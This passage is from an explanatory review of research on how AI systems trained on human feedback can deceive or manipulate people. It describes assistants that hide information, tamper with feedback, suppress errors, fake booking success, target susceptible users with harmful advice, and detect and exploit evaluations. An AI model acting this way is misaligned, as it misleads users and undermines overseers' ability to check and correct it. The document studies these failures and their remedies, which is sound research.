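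Armstrong had also objected that people often don't know their own values. One commenter replied that researchers intend these methods for short-term preferences rather than everything a person values. Christiano had the impression from a conversation with Stuart Russell that the machine should learn how people want to think through hard moral questions, then think them through that way. Both answers weaken the assumption that people know their own values but don't remove it. Ten years later, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still assume that the person knows the objective from the start, which is reasonable for someone building a tower of blocks but less so for someone choosing a career.

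### Hiding information from someone with the same goal

A learner that has exactly the person's goal and knows it in full can still gain by limiting what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person choosing between two settings for a computer command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the person a manual with the exact values or a summary that shows only which setting is better.

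Suppose the person follows the Boltzmann formula with β at 1. With the manual, they pick the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average value of 3.86. With the summary, they value the better setting at 4 and pick it 98.2% of the time, for an average value of 3.93. The assistant therefore withholds the manual.

The gain comes entirely from the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. Someone who always picks the better setting once they know which it is would lose nothing by reading the manual. An assistant that wrongly applied the assumption to this person would hide information from them for no benefit.

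An assistant may also interfere in order to learn. In another of their examples, a person chooses between two computers of the same general type for a job. The assistant makes one look like a different type so that the person's choice will reveal a strong preference, which the assistant can use later. The person chooses honestly, but one of the computers is not the type it appears to be.

Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason for interfering disappears if the person and the assistant can tell each other everything relevant without sacrificing anything to do so. They avoid the word "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still work out accurate probabilities from what they see. Most people who use an assistant, however, don't know how it decides what to show them.

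### Removing the incentive or hiding it

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal diagrams to find out whether a learner can gain by tampering with feedback. The designer draws an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects, then looks for routes from the learner's actions to its reward. When a learner takes feedback at face value while it acts, there are two:

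action → state of the world → reward

action → feedback → inferred reward function → reward

The learner is supposed to earn its reward through the upper route, but the lower route gives it an incentive to tamper. Feedback is harmless if it can affect the reward only by changing the learner's later behaviour, because the learner then gains from feedback only when it is informative.

Everitt and Hutter's main example is a grid containing rocks and diamonds. A person either likes each kind of item (+1) or dislikes it (−1). The learner can ask an expert, who tells the truth about these preferences, or a fool, who always says that the person likes both. Suppose the learner can collect one rock and one diamond, and likes and dislikes are equally common. If it asks the expert, it collects only what the person likes and scores 1 on average. If it asks the fool, it collects both and calculates its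 score as 2, though the true average is 0. Everitt and Hutter also imagine a city run by an AI that learns from residents' feedback on a website. The AI discovers that it can submit feedback too, and soon approves all its own actions.

#### Designs that remove the incentive

A designer can cut the lower route by making the learner plan as if its current estimate of the reward function will never change. New feedback still updates the estimate, but the learner never plans to bring about an update. In the grid, it meets the expert or the fool only by chance, so the designer has to make honest feedback easier to find. The learner also has no reason to protect the person's ability to give feedback, and may destroy it by accident.

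In a discussion of *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, a commenter suggested a similar design, and someone replied that the current estimate depends on what the learner has done. That is true, but a learner that ignores this effect when it plans has no reason to exploit it. However, if the learner judges plans by its current estimate and also knows that feedback will change its later behaviour, it gains by preventing feedback. Everitt and Hutter describe such a learner running away from both the expert and the fool.

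An uninfluenceable design instead connects the reward directly to what the person wants, and treats feedback only as evidence about it. A Bayesian learner can't expect its own estimate to move in a particular direction:

expected future probability of a reward function = its current probability

If the learner knows that the fool praises everything, it learns nothing by visiting the fool. It also has a reason to keep the person able to give feedback, because it gains from better information.

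All this depends on the human model that the designer supplies, which must specify how likely each answer is in every situation, including those in which the learner has interfered. If the model treats the fool and the expert as equally reliable, the learner may ask both and average their answers. Everitt and Hutter therefore recommend making the learner indifferent to changes in its human model, so that it doesn't resist when someone corrects the model.

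The counterfactual design relies less on the human model. Suppose the default policy stays in the left half of the grid, where only the expert is. The learner can explore everywhere, but it pursues the reward function it would have inferred from the expert's answer under the default policy. The designer can trust that hypothetical answer because it comes from following a safe policy. This works only if the designer knows of a safe policy and the learner can predict that policy's results well.

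For systems that answer questions, Everitt and Hutter mention a proposal by Armstrong that makes the prediction easier to check. The designer decides at random whether anyone reads each answer. When nobody reads an answer, the designer can observe what happens without the system's influence.

#### Measures that leave it in place

A designer can encrypt the feedback or isolate the program that stores it. The learner would still gain by breaking these protections, and Everitt and Hutter expect that a capable enough system would find a way to do so. The protections are useful against weaker systems, but their success in tests is little evidence that the incentive has gone.

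Making a learner short-sighted can also remove its incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who at first hates conspiracy theories but will come to love them if a recommender shows him some. The first recommendation scores −100 and each later one scores 100. A recommender that looks two steps ahead gains nothing by converting him, but one that looks three steps ahead gains 100. Looking only one step ahead is still unsafe, because clickbait scores well immediately but loses the user's trust later.

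Another option is to score everything by the reward function the person had at the start. The recommender then leaves Bob alone if he starts out hating conspiracy theories. If he starts out as a believer, it keeps him believing and converts him back if he loses interest.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a learner whose user can change, and find that each either allows harmful influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their most careful proposal permits a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. The Bob who hates conspiracy theories and the Bob who loves them disagree about every recommendation, so the recommender can only do nothing.

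## What training on human approval has taught language models to do

A learner can influence its teachers without planning ahead. Training on human approval strengthens whatever raters reward, and raters can only reward what looks good to them. A model can therefore get more approval either by doing better work or by making its work look better, and training reinforces both in the same way.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early example from 2017 in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The raters watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it appeared to be holding the ball. The raters weren't lying, and nobody had designed the hand to fool them. In chatbots, the best-known result of this kind is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

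### Raters who see only part of what happened

The usual formula for RLHF assumes that raters know what they are rating. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when raters see only part of it, such as a log of an assistant's work. The rater forms a belief about what the assistant did, then rates the average value of the possibilities:

apparent value = Σ P(what happened | what the rater saw) × value of what happened

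A learner that ignores this step mistakes the apparent value for the true one, and the assistant then trains to maximise appearances.

In one example, an assistant installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit for graphics chips. Installing CUDA adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5 because the user dislikes hidden errors.

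Suppose the log mentions the driver and nothing else. Either the assistant stopped there, for a total of 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a total of −5. If the user thinks these are equally likely, the result appears to be worth −2. An open failure totals −4, so hiding the error makes the result look 2 points better to the user when it is actually 1 point worse.

The table gives the average values for two situations that Lang and colleagues tested. Suspicion is the probability the user assigns to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the driver.

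| After installing the driver, the assistant | True value (CUDA works 50% of the time, suspicion 50%) | Apparent value | True value (CUDA works 10% of the time, suspicion 90%) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When CUDA works half the time, the assistant should try it and show any error, but RLHF trains it to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The assistant looks better than if it behaved in the truly best way, and the user overestimates its results more, in this case by an average of 1.5 instead of 0.

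When installing CUDA rarely works, the assistant should stop after installing the driver. But a suspicious user would take the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so RLHF trains the assistant to attempt a CUDA installation that will probably fail, to show that it has nothing to hide. This is overjustification, in which the assistant does worse work to stop the user from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next.

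"When Your AIs Deceive You" considers the case where what the rater sees depends entirely on what happened, with no random noise. It proves that if training then prefers a worse behaviour to a truly best one because the worse one looks better, the result must be deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Neither definition requires the assistant to intend anything.

More suspicion is not a general solution. With these numbers, hiding errors stops benefiting the assistant only when the user's suspicion exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. At that level, the user also penalises an assistant that sensibly stopped. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaves would be neither too trusting nor too suspicious on average, but would also have little need to look at the log.

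### When modelling the rater's beliefs helps

A learner can try to correct for what the rater didn't see by looking for a reward function that would produce the ratings, given the rater's beliefs. This works in another of the examples, where the assistant has installed the programming language Python and can try to install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. Trying to install NumPy adds 5 to the reward if it works and subtracts 1 if it fails. By default the log shows only errors, so to the rater a successful installation looks the same as no attempt.

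If the user is 90% sure that a quiet log means success, the quiet log appears to add 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. Ordinary RLHF then trains the assistant to skip NumPy and still get credit for it. If the user is only 10% sure, the assistant instead learns to print a long report that the user doesn't want.

A learner that correctly models the user's beliefs avoids both mistakes. It can infer from the unambiguous logs that skipping NumPy adds nothing. It then divides 4.5 by 0.9 and recovers the true value of 5.

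The correction fails for CUDA because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. The learner can therefore infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the ratings. If the user thinks the two kinds are equally likely, the ratings are the same when both are worth 10 as when a success with errors showing is worth 0 and one with errors suppressed is worth 20. More ratings can't distinguish these cases, and a learner that settles on the second will train the assistant to suppress errors.

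Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four simulated cases, and it led to the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, where CUDA works half the time, the assistant still hid errors. The theory had also predicted some ambiguity in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attribute the good result there to luck.

If the ratings leave no ambiguity, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs provably causes only a small error in the inferred values. If ambiguity remains, the learner can choose a reward function that fits the ratings perfectly but leads to worse behaviour than if it had ignored the rater's beliefs.

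The larger practical difficulty is that nobody can write down the probability a person gives to every explanation of a long log. Lang and Forré therefore describe the person's beliefs using a few features the person cares about. In their example, someone evaluates pieces of code and cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. One valid piece contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. If the evaluator never notices any vulnerabilities, the ratings contain no information about whether vulnerabilities are bad, and a reward function that favours them still fits the ratings.

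Adding a piece of code in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator gives this piece a score of −3, and gives a score of 2 to an otherwise identical piece that they wrongly believe is safe. A learner that knows what the evaluator believed about each piece infers that they value a vulnerability at −5, and can mark down the code that fooled them. A learner that took the ratings at face value would see two pieces with the same flaw and very different scores.

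More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the examples vary enough to separate the features, but the learner still has to know those beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest getting them from a large AI model, whose internal representations may already include the concepts that people use. The model's concepts don't have to match the evaluator's exactly, as long as weighted sums can translate between them. Lang and Forré report no experiments.

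### Wrong answers that people believe

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. Each answer about a passage came with an argument. Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience then judged the output, with limits of three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. The researchers paid them more for correct judgements and didn't tell them whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

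They used two reward functions for the passages. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about them, and the other came from general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | People's judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
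|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward specific to the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. People put in as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on passages in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

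After RLHF, the models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their incorrect programs became harder to read, so people had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before RLHF passed 58.3%, but people could more easily see that it was wrong.

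Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the bad programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Such probes had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared. The probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF model, so success against planted deception is weak evidence that a detector will find deception that arises unintentionally in training.

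### Whether the experiment created its own result

Wen and colleagues presented these results as the unintended outcome of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who tried to build on the work, disagreed. In a December 2025 critique, they argued that faults in the set-up made misleading answers almost inevitable.

The training code cut the passages so short that, by the critics' estimate, 86–88% of questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward functions weren't given the passages. Since the model couldn't find the right answer and its reward couldn't be based on checking it, training could only make the arguments sound more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the training, their models chose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time. About a third of the programming problems also exceeded the length limit, and a tight limit on the length of programs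 may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

The critics then corrected and reran the passage experiment that had used the general reward. They used a newer model, gave it and the reward function the full passages, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but again left out the text missing from the original experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

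In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues said that many developers outside the leading companies also have to cut long inputs. They had withheld the passages from the reward function on purpose, because real raters often don't have time to check a long document. They still described the deception as unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

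The critique weakens the claim that standard RLHF usually has this effect. If a model can find the right answer and its judge can recognise it, answering correctly is an easier way to earn reward than misleading people. But the critics didn't repeat the human study or rerun the programming task or the other passage task, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after this training still stands. It also fits the theory of Lang and colleagues, since the judge saw only part of what mattered. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when raters can't check the work, though it is a poor guide to how often that happens.

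### A small minority of susceptible users

Chatbot companies can also train on ratings from their users, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using other language models to simulate the users. They repeatedly trained Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that already had safety training, on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The conversations covered therapy, booking travel, advice about risky actions and political questions.

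Harmful behaviour appeared after a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the software always returned an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In the political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with the user's view, however extreme. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

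At first, all the simulated users' ratings rewarded such behaviour. For the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made most users reward good advice and only a few reward encouragement of harmful habits, such as drug use. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else good advice. It still did so when the background didn't describe these users as gullible.

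Training on user ratings can reward a model for giving harmful advice even if only a small minority of users like it. Suppose susceptible users rate harmful advice 1 and good advice 0, and everyone else does the reverse. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that always gives good advice averages 0.98, and one that always gives harmful advice averages 0.02. A model that gives harmful advice only to the susceptible users averages 1.00. That is only 0.02 more than always giving good advice, but treating the other 98% well doesn't reduce the gain.

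Such behaviour is also hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 conversations chosen at random has a 36% chance of seeing none that involve a susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. Williams and colleagues let a model trained on therapy conversations reason privately before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for users, though it sometimes also wrote about manipulating them for their own benefit. The researchers compare these justifications to the reasons people find for what they already want to do.

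They tried two main remedies:

| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| Mixing in safety training, up to 75% of the data | Harmful behaviour fell little, but scores on safety tests improved |
| Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data | Harmful behaviour often fell, but some models learned subtler manipulation |

Mixing in safety data may be worse than doing nothing if a developer relies on the tests, because the model looks safer without being much safer. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the booking model from lying about reservations, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and political conversations, the model learned harmful behaviour even from the borderline cases that the filter let through.

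One objection is that the researchers simulated the users and chose what they would reward. Williams and colleagues accept that some of the conversations were unrealistic, especially those in which users enjoyed the results of risky actions. They reply that the findings matter as long as a small share of real users give similar ratings. That share could include people who like having their views confirmed, who judge advice before its effects appear, or who can't see what the software did. This is a reasonable argument that the mechanism could work outside the simulation, but the simulation doesn't show how strongly real people reward bad advice or how easily a model could identify those who do. The researchers didn't train on real users because of cost and ethical problems.

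### Sycophancy in a deployed chatbot

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its usual tests looked good and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. None of its release checks tested specifically for sycophancy.

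The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If training teaches a model to please users at their expense, asking whether users are pleased will make the problem look like an improvement.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the episode how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings. But the episode does show that such behaviour also appears outside experiments built to produce it. Chandna and colleagues, who are sceptical of the passage experiment, agree that production systems have learned to mislead people through training on user feedback. Carroll worked on both that critique and the experiments with simulated users.

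The critics distinguish user feedback from the ratings of paid workers. One reason for the difference, according to Williams and colleagues, is that a chatbot usually has no information about the worker who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. It may have a lot of information about a user, especially if it keeps a record of earlier conversations. Training on user ratings is therefore riskier than training on paid workers' ratings, though neither users nor paid workers can penalise a failure they don't see.

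The error rates from 2024 don't apply to current models, which are far more capable and learn partly from automatic checks instead of human approval. But greater ability doesn't remove the problem Lang and colleagues describe. An agent that works for hours takes more actions that its user never sees, and a rater has less chance of checking them all.

Testing has also become less dependable. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes models that more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer who adds the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked therefore also has to check whether the model behaves the same way outside tests.

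## Measuring and judging changes in people's beliefs and preferences

A model trained on human approval can also get higher ratings by changing what people believe or want, so that their later ratings are sincere but favour a goal they would once have rejected. Not every such change is bad. Teachers routinely change what people believe and want, and a recommender that gets someone interested in jazz may have benefited them. A designer therefore needs to know how much a system changes people and which changes are wrong.

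### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, even between people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts definitions by whether they depend on the manipulator's incentives, its intentions, how hidden the influence is, or the harm it does. Other definitions depend on whether the influence bypasses the person's reason.

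Suppose a household assistant learns from Rosa's ratings of the drinks it serves. She prefers coffee, but the assistant makes it badly and gets better ratings for tea. It learns that her ratings improve if it often mentions, truthfully, that coffee late in the day can disrupt sleep. It never mentions that black tea contains caffeine too. After two months Rosa prefers tea, rates nearly every cup highly and sleeps a little better.

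The assistant has an incentive to change her taste, because the change raises its ratings. The incentive alone can't be enough for manipulation, since a system may have an incentive and never act on it.

Many definitions also require intention. Carroll and colleagues describe a test, inspired by criminal law, of whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited. Rosa's assistant could have kept quiet, it sees her ratings, and it benefits when they rise. But it may have foreseen nothing, and only learned that a remark about sleep tends to come before a good rating. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires only an intention to achieve some aim and recklessness about how, a standard the assistant arguably meets. The intention makes little difference to anyone trying to learn what Rosa wants, though, because her ratings favour tea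 just as strongly either way.

If manipulation is hidden influence, whether the assistant manipulates Rosa depends on what has to be hidden. She hears every remark but doesn't know that the assistant makes them because tea earns better ratings. Carroll and colleagues think hiddenness is probably necessary, since someone who knows about an influence and accepts it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. But hardly anyone knows how a recommender picks what to show them, so if that kind of ignorance is enough, almost every recommender counts as manipulative. Requiring hiddenness also excludes guilt trips, which can work even when the target sees what is going on. Carroll and colleagues would classify influence that someone notices and doesn't accept as coercion, but that seems the wrong word for a guilt trip, because the person still has all their options.

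Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion offers evidence that the person can examine. Rosa did examine a true claim, but she might have weighed it differently if she had known about the caffeine in tea. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar trick: someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes. The definition may also be too broad. A gruesome picture of what smoking does gives smokers no new information and works on their feelings, yet it isn't clearly manipulative.

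Rosa's assistant did nothing wrong under a definition that requires a harmful outcome, because she sleeps better than she would have without it. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act similarly prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues count the process itself as a harm, whatever the outcome, because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide for themselves. They also focus on the process because a developer can observe what a model does before its release but not what will happen to its users.

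None of these definitions works well alone in Rosa's case. Probably the most useful question for a designer is whether she would still choose tea after learning what the assistant left out, and why. Rosa can answer this herself without a theory of machine intentions, but her answer wouldn't be conclusive because by then she likes tea.

### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest persuasion experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models. In each conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, the model was instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

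The difference was 9.4 points in the average condition. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, and would move those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

Facts worked better than psychological technique. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Reframing the issue in moral terms moved people less than that plain instruction did. Information about the individual user added less than half a point on average, which is surprising given how much people worry about personalised persuasion.

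This resembles rational persuasion, but many of the models' claims were inaccurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Still, few people could check 22 claims in a short conversation, so it is hard to say whether the models appealed to their reason or overwhelmed it.

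All these models are now old. Hackenburg and colleagues found that using ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points of persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Developers' choices after the initial training may therefore matter more than size, and nobody can work out a current model's persuasiveness from its size alone.

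In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues collect other experiments, some with a human comparison:

| Topic | People | What they did | Change due to AI | Change due to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy issues | 25,982 | Read a message | 9 points | 8 points |
| Political propaganda | 8,221 | Read a text | 21 points | 23 points, from real covert propaganda |
| Answers to trivia questions | 1,242 | Had a conversation | 17 points | 9 points |
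| Social media | 1,506 | Wrote for five minutes with AI suggestions | 13 points | Not measured |
| Conspiracy theories | 2,190 | Had a conversation of three turns | Belief fell by 16.5 points | Not measured |

The experiments measured change in different ways, so the rows can't be ranked against one another. Compared with people in the same row, the AI did about as well in writing and better in conversation. In the writing experiment, fewer than 30% of participants noticed that the suggestions were biased. Comparisons with professional campaigning are weaker because, as *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) points out, earlier research compared its results only with advertisements from older experiments.

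### Manipulative tactics and their success

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model had a covert goal, such as getting people to support a policy, put more money into a risky fund or choose one of two invented food supplements. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics. They gave another version no such instructions and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A third group of people read cards with arguments slanted towards one side instead of talking to a model.

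In the policy conversations, 30.3% of responses from the version told to manipulate contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, compared with 8.8% from the other version. Yet both versions changed people's views on policy more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. A developer therefore can't conclude from a low count of manipulative phrases that a model has little influence.

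Some tactics may backfire. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, while conversations with attacks on outsiders tended to produce more. These are only correlations. For example, a model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

Results varied a lot by topic. The model influenced financial decisions the most and health decisions the least. When people already leaned towards the favoured supplement, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen that view. This may be partly because people found the health cards especially convincing, as they looked like reviews from a focus group. Results from India also differed from those from the UK and the US in most comparisons.

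The researchers tested actions as well as opinions. After talking to the model about a policy, people were more willing to sign a petition than those who had read the cards, but not significantly more willing to give up part of their bonus for the cause. In the financial task, those who talked to the model were more willing to stake bonus money on their chosen investment. All these figures measure the effect of a conversation compared with reading slanted cards, so they can't be compared directly with Hackenburg's, which use no persuasion as the baseline.

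Assistants with hidden aims can also sway people who only wanted advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which such assistants steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. In another, assistants with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs during everyday conversations, at least in the short term.

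Smith and colleagues then tested whether exposing the influence weakens it. They had 488 people seek advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim. For some, the interface labelled manipulative tactics during the conversation, explained how each might work and named the hidden incentive behind it. These people's beliefs moved 78% less towards the assistant's aim than other participants' did.

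That fits the view that manipulation relies on being hidden. But the labels also warned people that the assistant was untrustworthy, and a plain warning might have had much of the same effect. Since every participant talked to a harmful assistant, the experiment couldn't measure how often people would reject good advice that an interface wrongly flagged.

### What lasts and what the laboratory leaves out

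Part of the effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the original change remained one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes voter experiments in three countries whose effects also partly persisted for over a month. In the experiment on conspiracy theories, the effect was still there after two months. Akbulut and colleagues recorded people's views straight after the conversation and then debriefed them, so they did not measure whether the changes lasted.

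Effects are likely to be smaller outside the laboratory. Participants had agreed to take part, but few people may choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a machine. In daily life, people also hear from others who disagree, and they have more to lose by changing their minds when a decision is real. Someone who wants to influence the public also has to get a message in front of people, which often costs more than writing it. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread, and they cite a figure of about 1% for the AI-generated share of social media content flagged as misleading.

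The experiments could also understate the danger. One conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor guide to the influence of a companion app that someone confides in every day for a year. Bengio and colleagues mention recent research suggesting that people find AI more persuasive when they interact with it for longer and in more personal ways. Researchers can't easily test the effects of such long use, because an ethics board is unlikely to let them manipulate someone for a year.

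Most of these experiments are also limited as evidence about reward learning because they measured agreement with a statement, and someone can come to agree with a tax without wanting anything different for themselves. People's choices can also shift without any argument, as they did when Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries controlled the timing of rewards. The persuasion trials are therefore strong evidence that models can change stated beliefs, but much weaker evidence about lasting changes in what people want.

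### Separating a system's influence from ordinary change

People change without any help from AI. During an election campaign, political videos might rise from 20% to 30% of what someone wants to watch, whatever their recommender does. If the share rises to 50% with the recommender, the total change is 30 points, but the recommender is responsible for only 20 of them. Researchers call this part the induced preference shift:

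induced shift = preferences with the system − preferences without the system

Nobody can observe how a user's preferences would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues describe earlier work on recommenders that estimates this change. A designer can then penalise the recommender for shifting users' preferences, which reduces its incentive to make people easier to please.

Outsiders have a harder time measuring the shift, because companies rarely give them access to their recommenders. Outsiders can instead run an experiment in which people stop using the platform. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a study in which randomly chosen people gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election. Those people consumed less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. The study is better evidence about real life than a conversation in a laboratory, but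 it measures the effect of everything on Facebook, including friends' posts and advertisements, and not just the recommender.

### Whose wants to serve

Even a perfect estimate of the shift doesn't tell a designer which wants the system should serve. In later work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues treat the person's reward function as part of the situation that the system's actions can alter:

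P(next situation, next reward function | situation, reward function, action)

With this formula, a designer can predict how each plan would change the person. To pick the best plan, the designer still has to decide which of the person's reward functions to score the plans with.

One of their examples is Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant can do as she asks, or it can serve her fast food and soothe her worries until she stops minding.

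Suppose that when Alice is worried, she values a week of healthy meals at 5 and a week of fast food at −10. When she is relaxed, she values a week of fast food at 10. If the assistant serves healthy meals for ten weeks, she stays worried. If it serves fast food and soothes her, she is worried for the first week and relaxed after that.

| Wants that do the scoring | Healthy meals | Fast food and soothing | What the assistant does | The cost |
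|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those she had at the start | 50 | −100 | Serves healthy meals | It ignores any later change of mind, however sensible |
| Those she has each week | 50 | 80 | Soothes her | It accepts one bad week in order to change what she wants |
| Those she has at the end | 50 | 100 | Soothes her | Her original objection counts for nothing |

An assistant that serves Alice's wants of the moment will soothe her only if it plans far enough ahead, as with the recommender that converts Bob to conspiracy theories. An assistant that serves her final wants will soothe her even if it plans for a single week, because she will already be relaxed when she judges the outcome at the end of that week. Carroll and colleagues liken recommenders that maximise total clicks to the first assistant. They liken standard RLHF to the second, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

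Serving Alice's original wants protects her from being persuaded to change them. But suppose a doctor tells her in the fifth week that the problem has cleared up and she can eat what she likes. She now has a good reason to ask for a burger, but the assistant refuses because that is what she would have wanted in the first week.

The numbers in the table can't establish that the doctor's influence is legitimate and the assistant's isn't because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same mathematics can describe a story in which the assistant's influence seems good. Suppose Alice is recovering from an eating disorder and is terrified of ordinary food. An assistant that calms her until she can enjoy a burger now seems to be helping her, though every number is the same.

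Another option is to ask people how they want to change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Facebook's owner could ask users how much time they would like to spend on the site next month, and have the recommender consider the answer. It could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Asking is more respectful than guessing, but a company that earns money from people's time has a reason not to ask. Their approval afterwards is also weak evidence, since the relaxed Alice would approve of the soothing too.

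### Limiting influence against a baseline

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose a limit on how much. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, which is some other way the person's life could have gone:

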